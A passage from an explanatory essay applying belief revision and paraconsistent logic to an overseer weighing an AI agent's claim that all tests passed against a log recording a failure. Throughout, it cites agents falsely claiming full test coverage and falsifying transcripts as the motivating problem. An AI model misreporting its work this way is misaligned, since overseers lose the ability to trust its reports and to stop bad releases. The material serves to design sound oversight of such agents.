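Boutilier and colleagues recover Success by adding the assumption that false observations are impossible. An overseer who enters *p* as soon as the message arrives acts as if the agent's reports could not be false. This is risky, as the false claims of full coverage in OverclaimBench show.

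### A defence of Success

Gärdenfors had a good answer to part of this criticism. On his reading, *K* contains the sentences that someone accepts as true, and the person revises by *s* only after coming to accept *s*. Success then holds almost by definition. Friedman and Halpern find this reading reasonable but point out that observing something is often not enough to make someone accept it. Their example is a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster, drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the tower of Pisa, and sees them land together. One trial probably won't change the scientist's mind, though repeated trials might.

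Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, describe AGM as treating new information as more reliable than the old beliefs it contradicts. They call this policy "obviously not the right one in every situation", but say that AGM assumes the person has some good reason for it. The overseer therefore has to decide whether to believe the agent before the theory applies. That decision is easy if the input is *r*, but if the input is *p*, it is the very question the overseer needs to answer.

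### Operators that can refuse the input

Another response is to drop the Success postulate. *A Survey of non-Prioritized Belief Revision* (Hansson 1999) covers theories that give new information no special priority for being new. They differ in how the overseer decides what to reject, and each requires some input in advance.

*Semi-revision* works on a belief base. The overseer adds the input, even if this creates an inconsistency, and then removes the most dispensable sentences until the base is consistent. Adding *p* to {*l*, *L*, *R*} produces a contradiction between *p*, *l* and *L*, so the overseer must remove one of them, possibly *p*. The overseer needs to know in advance how *p* compares in value with *l* and *L*. The method does not apply directly to belief sets, because all inconsistent belief sets are the same.

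If the overseer refuses *p*, their beliefs are again {*l*, *L*, *R*}, which implies ¬*r*. They have just rejected the agent's claim, yet they are committed to believing that the agent never made it. They also still hold *R*, so they have learned nothing about the agent's reports from the false one. Any operator that refuses *p* and leaves these beliefs unchanged has the same fault. An overseer who refuses a claim still needs to record that the agent made it.

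*Screened revision*, which Makinson proposed in 1997, protects a set of core beliefs. The overseer refuses any input that contradicts the core and accepts any other input, giving up only beliefs outside the core. Suppose *l* and *L* are in the core and *R* is not. The overseer then refuses *p* but accepts *r*, which is compatible with *l* and *L*. The overseer must therefore give up *R*, and concludes that the report is false. The overseer reaches this verdict, the most natural one in the example, by entering the event as the input.

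The overseer has to choose the core in advance, and a bad choice is hard to undo. If *L* is in the core and an engineer later shows that the logging software mislabelled the result, the overseer would reject the engineer's finding because it contradicts *L*.

*Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) starts from a set *C* of credible sentences. If a new sentence *s* is in *C*, the overseer revises by *s* in the AGM way. Otherwise, the overseer's current belief set *K* stays as it is. The overseer therefore needs *C* in advance. Hansson and colleagues suggest several conditions on *C*, including that everything that follows from a credible sentence is also credible. They don't require *C* to contain everything that follows from its members taken together, because *p* and ¬*p* may each be credible while their conjunction is not.

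They also show how this approach relates to core beliefs. In a version of screened revision where the core is used only to decide whether to accept an input, choosing a core amounts to choosing a set *C* of credible sentences that satisfies three conditions: everything that follows from a credible sentence is credible, no credible sentence contradicts itself, and whenever "*s* or *t*" is credible, at least one of *s* and *t* is too. An overseer can therefore write down either the beliefs to protect or the claims to admit, whichever is easier. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) instead uses a plausibility ordering to determine which inputs are accepted, and a person ignores any input that would destabilise their beliefs.

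Accepting or refusing a whole message can be too crude. Suppose the agent writes, "I updated the parser, and all tests passed." This sentence implies *p*, so it is credible only if *p* is. An overseer who does not find *p* credible therefore has to refuse the whole sentence, including the part about the parser.

Bonanno (2019), in *Credible Information, Allowable Information and Belief Revision*, adds a middle category of *allowable* inputs, which a person takes seriously without fully believing. Given an allowable input *s*, the person keeps only the beliefs in both *K* and *K* ∗ *s*. In Bonanno's example, a detective who has dismissed a suspect finds new evidence against her and starts to consider her guilt possible again. If *p* is allowable, the overseer believes neither *p* nor ¬*p*, which would be a sensible reason to run the tests again. The overseer has to sort possible inputs into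 credible, allowable and rejected beforehand.

*Selective revision* can accept part of an input. Fermé and Hansson (1999), in *Selective revision*, define it as

*K* ∘ *s* = *K* ∗ *f*(*s*)

where *f* replaces *s* with a sentence the overseer is prepared to accept, typically one that follows from *s*. For the message about the parser, *f* could keep "the agent updated the parser" and drop *p*. It could also weaken *p* itself. If the log records a failure in test 12, *f*(*p*) might be "every test except test 12 passed", which follows from *p* and fits the log. Aravanis and Koutras develop the same idea for update. A robot told to move a cup to a table and fill it can still move the cup if it is broken, so the change it can make is a weaker version of the instruction. One of their variants always selects a weaker version that keeps as much of the original as is credible.

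In each case *f* has to be given in advance, and choosing it can be as hard as the original problem. When the agent reported that every test passed but test 12 failed, it is far from obvious that the overseer should believe the report about the other tests.

Selective revision can't turn *p* ("all tests passed") into *r* ("the agent reported that all tests passed"), because *p* does not imply *r*. But the overseer can enter the message as the conjunction of *r* and *p* and let *f* keep only *r*. The result is *K* ∗ *r*, the revision by the event of the agent making the report.

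### Where the judgement enters

The obvious objection to all of these operators is that the overseer wants to know whether to believe the agent, and each operator requires an answer to that question, or something close to it, before it can be applied. An overseer who already knew that *p* did not belong in *C* would have little need for a theory to reject it. AGM has a similar gap. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, note that AGM depends on preferences between beliefs but gives little guidance on how to get them from users, data or experts.

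The objection is correct, and no choice of operator will reveal whether the tests passed. The usual reply is that the operators show where the judgement enters and what form it takes, so other people can examine it. Suppose a team sets up an automated monitor to accept every completion message that does not contradict a list of protected facts. This is very close to screened revision. A colleague can read the list and ask why test results from the log are not on it. If the monitor simply writes "tests passed" into a status field whenever a message arrives, the colleague has no list to read and will find it much harder to notice that the team decided to trust the agent.

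This reply is more convincing when the input is *r*. The overseer can't judge whether *p* is credible without more or less deciding whether the tests passed. But to choose between *R* and *L*, the overseer can ask how often such reports are wrong and how often the logging software mislabels a result, and can use past runs to help estimate both rates before any contradiction arises.

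## Entrenchment: which belief should give way

An overseer who has entered both the agent's message and the log line as events still has to give up *R* or *L*. Belief revision theory settles this choice with an *entrenchment* ordering, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant the overseer is to give them up. Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard account in 1988. The ordering can rank *L* above *R* but can't show by how much.

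### The five postulates and the contraction rule

Write *s* ≤ *t* when *s* is at most as entrenched as *t*, *s* < *t* when it is less entrenched, and *s* ≡ *t* when the two tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five postulates:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If *s* ≤ *t* and *t* ≤ *u*, then *s* ≤ *u* | The ranking has no loops |
| Dominance | If *t* follows from *s*, then *s* ≤ *t* | A consequence is at least as hard to give up as whatever implies it |
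| Conjunctiveness | *s* ≤ (*s* and *t*), or *t* ≤ (*s* and *t*) | An "and" sentence is no easier to give up than its weaker part |
| Minimality | If *K* is consistent, *s* ∉ *K* if and only if *s* ≤ *t* for every *t* | Sentences the overseer doesn't believe are at the bottom |
| Maximality | If *t* ≤ *s* for every *t*, then *s* is a logical truth | Only logical truths are at the top |

Under Dominance, a claim is at least as entrenched as any claim that implies it. For example, "every test passed" implies "test 12 passed". An overseer can give up "every test passed" and still believe "test 12 passed", but can't consistently give up "test 12 passed" and still believe "every test passed". The claim about test 12 is therefore at least as hard to give up. Together, Dominance and Conjunctiveness make an "and" sentence exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part.

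The ordering then determines what survives a contraction. When the overseer gives up *s*, which must not be a logical truth, another belief *q* stays if and only if

*s* < (*s* or *q*).

The "or" sentence means "if *s* is false, *q* is still true". The overseer therefore keeps *q* if they hold the "or" sentence more firmly than *s*. Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that orderings of this kind produce exactly the contractions that satisfy AGM's basic postulates and two extra postulates about "and" sentences.

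### Three orders, three verdicts

The overseer again starts from *K* = Cn({*l*, *L*, *R*}) and must give up ¬*r* before adding *r*.

By the rule, *R* stays if ¬*r* < (¬*r* or *R*). Since *R* already means "¬*r* or *p*", (¬*r* or *R*) is equivalent to *R*, and the condition simplifies to ¬*r* < *R*. For *L*, the corresponding sentence is (¬*r* or *L*), which means "if the agent reported success, the log is accurate". We assume that the overseer ranks this sentence equal to *L*, because a message from the agent does not change how much they trust the log. We also assume that *l* outranks both *L* and *R*, since anyone can reopen the file.

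That leaves the rank of ¬*r*. Logically, ¬*r* is equivalent to the conjunction of *R*, "if *r*, then *L*" and "if *r*, then *l*", because if *r* were true, these three would imply both *p* and ¬*p*. A conjunction ranks with its lowest-ranked part, so ¬*r* ties with the lower of *R* and *L*. The overseer therefore keeps whichever of *R* and *L* ranks higher and gives up the other, or gives up both if they tie.

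| Order | What stays | What the overseer believes after adding *r* |
|---|---|---|
| *R* < *L* | *l* and *L* | A test failed, and the report is wrong |
| *L* < *R* | *l* and *R* | All tests passed, and the log is wrong |
| *R* ≡ *L* | *l* | Neither *p* nor ¬*p*, but either the report or the log is wrong |

In a tie, the overseer suspends judgement about the tests but still knows that one source has failed, which is a good reason to run them again.

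A tie between *R* and *L* is different from not knowing how they compare. If they tied, any small point in the log's favour would be enough to convince the overseer that a test had failed. An overseer who knows nothing about the logging software would probably need more evidence than that. But the first three postulates imply that any two sentences are comparable, so they cannot represent this overseer's uncertainty. The encyclopedia describes a version by Lindström and Rabinowicz that drops this requirement, but then a contraction can have more than one acceptable result.

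### What should fix the order

Gärdenfors proposed that when beliefs conflict, we should keep the ones with more explanatory power and informational value. Someone who has to give up either a law of nature or a single observation should generally keep the law, because it explains more.

Keeping the beliefs that explain the most is sensible advice for a scientist but poor advice for an overseer. The belief that an agent's reports are accurate may explain a great deal about a project, such as why the team released a version and why nobody repeated the tests, so giving it up would leave much unexplained. But much of the belief's value comes from the checking it has saved, which is not evidence that it is true.

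*Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) lists other grounds that people use, including how specific a belief is, how recently they adopted it, how long they have held it, how probable it is and how much authority its source has. For reports and logs, it helps to ask what each belief depends on. *L* follows if nobody altered the log entry, the software recorded the result correctly, and the entry concerns the same code at the same moment as the agent's claim. If the overseer has no other support for *L*, then *L* is only as entrenched as the weakest of these conditions. *R* depends on the agent having looked at the result, understood it and reported what it found. The measured rates of false reports give an overseer good reason to rank *R* below *L* in the ordinary case, but the answers to four questions about the record can change that.

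A record that the agent could not write to should rank above one that it could, so a record on a server the agent cannot reach should rank above a file in the agent's own working folder. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found falsification in the Hugging Face incident that was small in scale but affected roughly 7% of the transcripts.

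A record that software made at the time, such as a line the test program wrote as it finished, is better evidence than a history that someone assembled later. METR had to reconstruct the timestamps in some of its data and warned of small errors. Such errors hardly affect a count of messages, but they matter a lot when an overseer needs to know whether a test ran before or after a repair.

*Does a second record agree?* Suppose a build server, which tests the code separately, also records the failure. To believe the agent, the overseer would have to conclude that both records are wrong. The sentence "at least one of the two records is accurate" follows from the accuracy of either record, so Dominance lets it rank above both. If it also ranks above *R*, the overseer rejects the report, even if they would have believed it over either record alone. The postulates allow this ranking but don't require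 it. The overseer must judge whether the two records could fail together, as two copies of the same file would.

*Does it concern the same thing?* A perfect record of the wrong version of the program has no bearing on the claim.

These grounds can conflict. An execution log in the agent's folder may date from the moment of the test, while a build server's record is out of the agent's reach but dates from an hour later. Doyle expects such conflicts and points out that each ground usually ranks only some beliefs. He compares combining the grounds to combining voters' preferences, where Arrow's theorem rules out any method that meets a short list of reasonable conditions. An overseer therefore shouldn't expect a formula that turns the four grounds into one ranking. When the grounds conflict and a new test takes little effort, running it is better than arguing about the ranking.

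### When the log should lose

Suppose the agent reports that it ran the tests and they all passed, but the log shows no test run. The log contradicts the report only if it is complete as well as correct. "Every entry is correct and none is missing" implies "every entry is correct", so by Dominance the first belief cannot be more entrenched than the second. An overseer can consistently trust the log over the agent's report when the log records a failure, and still trust the report when the log only lacks an entry.

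Gaps in the record are common enough to matter. METR's investigators, working on OpenAI's premises, pointed out that their data was incomplete and received a fuller set of transcripts. They reported that a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. If the overseer in the example learns that the logging service was down for part of the run, the missing entry should count much less as evidence against the agent's report. But the overseer then has only the agent's word to go on, which is weak support for many kinds of claims.

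A stale result needs different treatment. Suppose the log records a failed test at 10:00 and a code change at 10:05, and the agent reports at 10:10 that all tests pass. Once each result is tied to its time, the two don't conflict, because the code changed in between. The overseer should keep the failure as a fact about 10:00 but stop using it as evidence about 10:10. If the log is complete and shows no later test run, however, the agent claimed that the new code passed without having a test result for it, even though the code may work.

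The log can also be about another branch, or parallel copy, of the program. The overseer can usually check this in seconds if there is a version identifier next to the result. Without one, *L* is only as entrenched as the overseer's guess about which version the software tested, so *L* and *R* may well be equally entrenched.

### Recovery and the discredited source

The contraction rule has a side effect that matters when a source turns out to be worthless. AGM contraction satisfies the *Recovery* postulate:

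*K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *s*) + *s*

If the overseer gives up *s* and later adds it again, every original belief comes back. For any original belief *q*, the sentence "*s*, or if *s* then *q*" is a logical truth, so it outranks *s*. Under the rule, the overseer therefore keeps "if *s* then *q*" when giving up *s*, and regains *q* when *s* returns.

The best-known counterexample to Recovery is about Cleopatra. Someone reads in a book that she had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later tells them that she did have a child. Recovery then requires them to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although their only source for this was the novel.

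The same thing could happen to an overseer. Suppose an agent reports that it has read two files. The overseer discovers that the text of the report came from an earlier job, and stops believing that the agent read either file. A server record then shows that the agent opened at least one of them. Under Recovery, the overseer must again believe that the agent read both, despite having had good reason to reject the report.

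Chopra, Ghose and Meyer defend the Recovery postulate in *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* for cases where all the information comes from the same source. If the source that made someone drop a belief later withdraws its statement, the reason for dropping the belief is gone. They accept that Recovery can fail when the new information comes from elsewhere, as with the server record. The distinction is helpful, but the identity of the source is probably not what matters. Suppose the colleague who noticed the copied text adds, "I checked, and it did open one of the files." Both statements come from the same person, yet the report is still a copy. The overseer should regain the old beliefs only if the colleague withdraws the finding about the copied text.

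*Recovery recovered* (2001) defends the postulate differently, arguing that people who say they are giving up one belief often mean to give up more, and that the context shows how much more. On this view, the overseer meant to drop everything that came from the copied report but misdescribed the change by naming only one sentence. A reviewer of the paper instead attributes the problem to AGM's belief sets, which don't record how anyone acquired or justified a belief. On either diagnosis, an overseer needs a record of what came from a report in order to drop all of it.

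Changing the contraction rule is less promising. In *severe withdrawal*, the overseer keeps *q* only if *s* < *q*, and Recovery fails, as desired. But the overseer also loses every belief no more entrenched than *s*, however unrelated. Giving up a claim about one agent's tests could mean also losing a belief about another agent's work on a different project.

### Storing beliefs with their sources

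Computer scientists had a practical solution before AGM existed. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* proposes that reasoning programs record the justification for each belief, so that they can find exactly which assumptions support it. Doyle published a system of this kind in 1979. Each reason in it has three parts:

(*I*, *O*, *c*)

The program believes *c* if it believes everything in the list *I* and nothing in the list *O*. It holds a belief only if some non-circular chain of reasons leads to it.

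Let *d* be "there is a specific reason to doubt this report", and let *v* be "this version is ready for release". An overseer's program could store *r* as a basic fact, along with two reasons:

- ({*r*}, {*d*}, *p*): believe that all tests passed if the agent reported it and there is no specific reason to doubt the report.
- ({*p*}, {}, *v*): believe that the version is ready if all tests passed.

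The program's beliefs at first include *p* and *v*. When the overseer adds *d*, the program drops both but keeps *r*. If a build server later reports that the tests passed, the overseer can add that as a separate reason for *p*. This restores *p* and *v* but nothing else from the agent's report. In the two-file case, the server record would restore only "the agent read at least one".

Such a program still needs an order of entrenchment. When the overseer marks a contradiction, Doyle's system traces it back to the assumptions behind it and withdraws one of them, but never a basic fact. With *r* and *l* stored as facts and *R* and *L* as assumptions, the system would find the same two candidates as before and would still need a way to choose between them.

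Gärdenfors thought that tracking sources took far too much effort for what it achieves, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Doyle replies that Gärdenfors never compared the effort each approach requires. When the reasons have an empty *O* list, the time for an update grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. Revision with a fixed entrenchment ordering can take exponential time, as can an update when reasons have exceptions like *d*.

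Gärdenfors also suggested that an entrenchment ordering could already contain the reasons for beliefs. Under the definition he discussed, *s* is a reason for *t* if giving up *s* would mean giving up *t*. Doyle points out that this fails when a belief has two independent supports. If both the agent and the build server report success, the overseer can give up either report and still believe *p*, so by this definition neither report is a reason for *p*.

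The claim that justifications seldom need withdrawing is hard to defend for agents' reports, because Yang and colleagues often found unfaithful claims in them. Gärdenfors has a stronger case about human memory. Doyle accepts the experimental finding that people rarely remember why they believe something and often go on believing it after the evidence has been discredited. An overseer who relies on memory may therefore remain confident in a release long after learning that the test report was false. A computer can easily store the source next to the claim.

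### Changing the order itself

AGM uses an ordering to revise beliefs once, but does not supply a new ordering for the next revision. *Belief Revision I* (Huber, 2014) gives the example of Sophia, who trusts weather forecasts and hears one that predicts rain on Tuesday. Tuesday is sunny, so either she misheard the forecast or forecasts are less reliable than she thought, and AGM no longer ranks the two possibilities. An overseer who has just rejected one report is in the same position when the next piece of evidence arrives.

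Darwiche and Pearl (1997) proposed four more postulates in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*. For these postulates, *K* has to include the ordering as well as the beliefs.

| Condition | Requirement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| *t* implies *s* | (*K* ∗ *s*) ∗ *t* = *K* ∗ *t* | A more specific finding makes the earlier one redundant |
| *t* implies ¬*s* | (*K* ∗ *s*) ∗ *t* = *K* ∗ *t* | A contradictory finding cancels the earlier one |
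| *s* ∈ *K* ∗ *t* | *s* ∈ (*K* ∗ *s*) ∗ *t* | If *t* alone would lead to *s*, learning *s* first does not prevent it |
| ¬*s* ∉ *K* ∗ *t* | ¬*s* ∉ (*K* ∗ *s*) ∗ *t* | If *t* alone would not rule out *s*, learning *s* first does not make it do so |

The requirement about contradictory findings is the most disputed. Robert Stalnaker devised a counterexample with coins and five witnesses. *When is an example a counterexample?* (Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn, 2013) examines it in detail. The counterexample carries over to tests. Suppose a program has a unit suite and an integration suite, and the overseer thinks their results are independent. The agent reports that both passed. The log, which the overseer trusts more, records that both failed. A new run on a separate server, which the overseer trusts most, then shows that the unit suite passed. The new run did not include the integration suite,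 so the overseer should still believe the log's record that the integration suite failed.

The postulate requires the opposite. "The unit suite passed" contradicts the log's "both failed", so the overseer must proceed as if the log had never existed. The overseer then relies on the agent's original report and concludes that the integration suite passed too. The table shows how the ordering changes when each new finding moves every possibility that fits it ahead of every possibility that doesn't. Each pair lists the unit suite first.

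| Evidence so far | Possibilities, from most to least plausible |
|---|---|
| Agent: both passed | pass/pass; then the other three, tied |
| Log: both failed | fail/fail; pass/pass; then pass/fail and fail/pass, tied |
| New run: unit suite passed | pass/pass; pass/fail; fail/fail; fail/pass |

Pacuit and colleagues find the problem in the middle row, where the overseer already considers two passes more plausible than one pass and one failure, as though the suites tended to pass or fail together. That could be reasonable if both suites depended on the same database, but nothing in the example suggests such a link. They show that a probabilistic model with separate variables for the facts and the reports gives the expected answer, and they regard the example more as a misapplication of the theory than as a refutation of it. Stalnaker (2008) is more pessimistic in *Iterated Belief Revision*,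 concluding that little of substance can be said about repeated revision without explicitly representing where the information came from.

The main proposals for changing the order differ in how much of it they change. The table uses *lexicographic revision*, which Abhaya Nayak proposed. Boutilier describes *natural revision* in *Iterated Revision and Minimal Change of Conditional Beliefs*. This method changes the order as little as possible, so only the most plausible possibilities that fit the new finding move to the front.

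Both methods satisfy all four postulates, but they behave differently if the overseer enters each suite's result separately. Lexicographic revision gives the right answer, a pass for the unit suite and a failure for the integration suite, while natural revision still ends with two passes. An overseer who uses lexicographic revision should therefore split a log into single results before entering them. But the method always gives priority to the latest input, so it works here only because the evidence happened to arrive in order of reliability.

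In *two-dimensional* revision, each input comes with an instruction about how firmly to accept it, for example "at least as firmly as the log". The overseer can then read the sources in any order without automatically trusting the last one most. But someone has to supply the comparison, and it should change as the overseer learns more about the sources. If an agent's last three reports were false, the overseer should accept its fourth less firmly.

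## Paraconsistent logic: keeping both claims on file

An overseer who settles a conflict too early can lose evidence. Suppose the overseer trusts the agent's reports slightly more than the log, gives up *L* when the two conflict, and concludes that the tests passed. An hour later, a build server also records a failure. Because the overseer no longer counts the log, they weigh the agent's report against only the build server's record and believe the report again. Together, the two separate records of a failure might have outweighed the report.

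The overseer could instead keep every claim on file until more evidence arrives. But other people and programs may need the file in the meantime, and they can't usefully reason from it with classical logic, because a contradiction implies every sentence. A *paraconsistent logic* is one in which a contradiction does not imply every sentence. *A Survey of Paraconsistent Logics* (Middelburg, 2011) describes several ways to build one. Some logics stop people from joining *p* and ¬*p* into a single sentence, and others change how negation works. Still others add truth values, and this approach best fits reports and logs.

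### Four values

Nuel Belnap proposed his four values in 1977 for a computer that answers questions from a database. Antunes and Rodrigues (2024) explain in *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic* that the values describe what sources have told the computer rather than the world itself.

| Value of *p* | Has a source affirmed *p*? | Has a source denied *p*? | In the example |
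|---|---|---|---|
| T (told true) | Yes | No | Only the agent's report has arrived |
| F (told false) | No | Yes | Only the log has arrived |
| B (both) | Yes | Yes | Both have arrived |
| N (neither) | No | No | Nothing has arrived |

A status field with the options "passed", "failed" and "unknown" would combine the last two rows, N and B. In both cases someone should run the tests, but with B someone should also find out which source went wrong.

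Jakl (2025), in *Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science*, writes each value as a pair. The first number is 1 if a source has affirmed the sentence and the second is 1 if a source has denied it, so T = (1, 0), F = (0, 1), B = (1, 1) and N = (0, 0). Three rules then give the value of any longer sentence:

- ¬(*a*, *d*) = (*d*, *a*)
- (*a*, *d*) and (*a′*, *d′*) = (the smaller of *a* and *a′*, the larger of *d* and *d′*)
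- (*a*, *d*) or (*a′*, *d′*) = (the larger of *a* and *a′*, the smaller of *d* and *d′*)

Negation therefore swaps T and F and leaves B and N alone. The other two rules produce these tables:

| | and T | and F | and B | and N | or T | or F | or B | or N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | T | F | B | N | T | T | T | T |
| **F** | F | F | F | F | T | F | B | N |
| **B** | B | F | B | F | T | B | B | T |
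| **N** | N | F | F | N | T | N | T | N |

The strangest entry is "B and N", which gives F. Suppose *p* is B and nobody has checked whether the manual is up to date. The sentence "all tests passed and the manual is up to date" is F because the log contradicts its first half and no source has affirmed its second half. F means only that the sentence has so far been denied and not affirmed, so the value changes to B if someone later confirms that the manual is up to date.

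Basu (2026), in *How a computer might think*, treats this case differently by reading N as "not known yet". Joining a sentence with this value to one with the value B also gives N, since the missing answer could still turn out either way. A fifth value covers what nobody can ever know. An overseer could use these two values to distinguish a log that hasn't arrived yet from one that someone has deleted. The drawback is that in the first of Basu's two logics, "*p* or *q*" no longer always follows from *p*.

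Belnap's values have two orderings. The *truth ordering* runs from F at the bottom to T at the top, with B and N in between, and the *information ordering* runs from N at the bottom to B at the top, with T and F in between. New testimony can only move a sentence up the information ordering. Once *p* has reached B, no further message can change its value, so one report contradicted by ten logs gets the same value as one report contradicted by one log. The overseer can move *p* out of B only by removing some of the testimony.

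The value also doesn't record who affirmed or denied the sentence, which causes trouble when one monitor passes it to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* describes a server that receives a report from one computer that a sentence is only true, and from another that it is both true and false. The four values can't represent this combination of reports. An overseer who collects results from several monitors can avoid this problem by having them pass on the original entries with their sources. The entries "the agent affirmed *p*" and "the log denied *p*" then combine into B.

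### What still follows

In Belnap's logic, a conclusion follows from some premises if it is T or B whenever all the premises are T or B. Suppose *p* is B, and a source has told the overseer that the agent updated the parser. The overseer can still infer "the agent updated the parser and all tests passed", and also the first half alone. The overseer cannot infer that the agent deleted the customer database, because that sentence can be N while *p* and ¬*p* are both B. The file can therefore still be used to answer questions about the parser, even though its claims about the tests conflict.

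Sentences such as *R* and *L* are harder to handle. Antunes and Rodrigues point out that Belnap's logic has no "if" that supports *modus ponens*, the inference of *t* from *s* and "if *s* then *t*". The overseer could read *R* as "¬*r* or *p*", but *p* would not follow from that disjunction and *r*, because *r* might be B.

Middelburg describes a logic that repairs this. It extends the philosopher Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, which uses only T, F and B, with a conditional that is T when its first part is F and otherwise has the value of its second part. With this conditional, the overseer can keep all four sentences of the running example:

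1. *r* and *R* imply *p*.
2. *l* and *L* imply ¬*p*, so *p* must be B.
3. *R* and *L* each have the value of their second part, so they are B too.
4. *r* and *l* can both be T, and nothing follows about the customer database.

The file now fairly describes what the overseer knows. It shows a conflict over whether the tests passed and whether the report and the log are accurate, but none over whether the agent sent the message or what the log contains.

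In this logic, *l*, *L* and *R* no longer imply ¬*r*, because *p* might be B. The overseer therefore avoids the awkward conclusion that the agent never sent its message, but can no longer make a reasonable prediction about what the agent will report.

### When the release should stop

The same weakness is more serious in a safety rule. Let *s* be "the release must stop", and suppose the team's rule is "*p* or *s*": either all tests passed or the release must stop. The log supplies ¬*p*. In classical logic, *s* follows by *disjunctive syllogism*: if one of two claims is true and it isn't the first, it must be the second.

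If *p* is B and *s* is N, then "*p* or *s*" is T and ¬*p* is B. Both premises hold, but *s* does not follow. Normally, if *p* is denied, "*p* or *s*" can hold only if *s* does. Here a source has also affirmed *p*, which is enough to support "*p* or *s*" without *s*.

While the log is the only source, *p* is F and the rule works. When the agent then falsely reports that all tests passed, *p* becomes B, and the overseer can no longer infer that the release must stop. A program that ships unless it finds an order to stop would then ship the release, even though the logic does not imply that the release may go ahead.

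#### Marking sentences as consistent

One remedy is a *consistency operator*, written °*p*, which means that *p* is not B. Middelburg shows how to define it by adding a sentence ⊥ that is always F:

°*p* = (*p* → ⊥) or (¬*p* → ⊥)

If *p* is T, the second half is T, and if *p* is F, the first half is T. If *p* is B, both halves are F, and so is °*p*. Adding °*p* to the premises restores the inference because °*p* rules out B, ¬*p* then leaves F as the only value for *p*, and *s* must hold.

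This doesn't help the overseer in the example, where *p* is B and °*p* is false. If the overseer had asserted °*p* in advance, every sentence would follow again, because no assignment of values satisfies *p*, ¬*p* and °*p* together. The operator is useful for the rest of the file. If an agent makes forty claims and the log contradicts one, the overseer can mark the other thirty-nine as consistent and reason about them classically.

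Nobody has to add the marks by hand. Middelburg mentions logics, including a version of Priest's, based on interpretations with as little inconsistency as possible. They treat a sentence classically until it is involved in a conflict. The overseer may then have to withdraw conclusions that relied on the sentence being consistent, which is reasonable when a log has just contradicted it.

#### Acting on the denial

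The team can also rewrite the rule as "if ¬*p*, then *s*", using the conditional from Middelburg's logic. In classical logic this is equivalent to "*p* or *s*", but here it is stronger. When ¬*p* is B, the conditional has the same value as *s*, so accepting the rule means accepting *s*. The ¬*p* in the log therefore stops the release regardless of what the agent reports.

Treating a conditional as an instruction is an old idea. *Relevance Logic in Computer Science* credits Shapiro and Wand with suggesting in 1976 that an implication in a question-answering system should also serve as a useful rule of inference.

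This is a better remedy for safety rules, but it triggers unsafe ones just as easily. If the team also has the rule "if *p*, ship", the agent's report triggers it, and the file then contains orders both to stop and to ship. The team could require *p* to be exactly T before shipping, meaning that some source has affirmed it and none has denied it. A program can check this by reading the file, although Belnap's "and", "or" and "not" can't express it.

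Under these two rules, any denial stops the release, and an affirmation allows it only if nothing contradicts it. A faulty log could then hold up good code, which is probably acceptable if a delay does much less harm than a bad release. The team has to make that judgement, because affirmations and denials are symmetric in the logic.

### Separating evidence from truth

Even without a conflict, assigning *p* the value T may overstate the evidence. If the agent's report is the only entry, *p* is T, although the overseer has only one agent's word for it. Walter Carnielli and Abilio Rodrigues's *logics of evidence and truth* distinguish evidence from truth. In these logics, asserting *p* means that there is evidence that *p* is true, and asserting ¬*p* means that there is evidence that *p* is false. Evidence can be misleading, so there can be evidence for both *p* and ¬*p*, and there may also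 be evidence for neither.

A further sentence, also written °*p*, means that the evidence about *p* is conclusive. It implies "*p* or ¬*p*", and together with both *p* and ¬*p* it implies every sentence. So once °*p* is on file, *p* behaves classically, and asserting *p* amounts to asserting that *p* is true.

In Middelburg's logic, °*p* holds automatically if *p* is not B. In Carnielli and Rodrigues's logics, someone has to add °*p* separately, even when there is no evidence against *p*, so an unchallenged report of success gives the overseer *p* without °*p*. That suits a source whose reports are wrong as often as the measured rates suggest.

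Suppose the overseer now reruns the tests on the right version, sees a failure and wants to add °*p*. The file still contains both *p* and ¬*p*, so every sentence would follow if °*p* were added. The overseer first has to remove *p*, while keeping *r*, the statement that the agent reported *p*. These logics let the overseer wait for conclusive evidence, but the overseer still has to revise the file to settle the question.

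### Revising through an inconsistent stage

AGM revision removes ¬*s* before it adds *s*, so the overseer never holds both. Belief bases also allow the opposite order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives both versions for a base *A*, where +′ adds a sentence without adding its consequences:

- *Internal revision*: *A* ∗ *s* = (*A* ÷ ¬*s*) +′ *s*
- *External revision*: *A* ∗ *s* = (*A* +′ *s*) ÷ ¬*s*

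Between the two steps of internal revision, the overseer believes neither *s* nor ¬*s*, whereas between the two steps of external revision, the overseer believes both. If the base is {*l*, *L*, *R*} and the message arrives, external revision first produces {*r*, *l*, *L*, *R*} and then removes one of *l*, *L* and *R*. Internal revision offers the same three choices, but the overseer has to choose before filing the message instead of filing it at once and choosing later.

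*Consolidation* is only the removal step, in which the overseer makes an inconsistent base consistent by giving up enough of its more dispensable sentences. Unlike external revision, it doesn't protect the newest sentence, so the overseer can remove *r* too. That would be right if the message turned out to belong to another job. Adding a sentence and then consolidating is semi-revision, described earlier.

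Waiting solves the problem of the second record. Let *m* be "the build server records a failure" and *M* be "if the build server records a failure, not all tests passed". An overseer who has filed everything has the base {*r*, *R*, *l*, *L*, *m*, *M*}. It contains two minimal inconsistent sets:

- {*r*, *R*, *l*, *L*}
- {*r*, *R*, *m*, *M*}

Giving up *R* resolves both conflicts. To believe the agent and keep both *r* and *R*, the overseer would have to give up one sentence about the log and another about the build server. The overseer can see this now, but couldn't when the conflicts came up one at a time. The order of arrival doesn't matter either, because the base ends up the same. The overseer still needs an entrenchment ordering to choose, but only has to choose once.

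### Belief sets that can hold a contradiction

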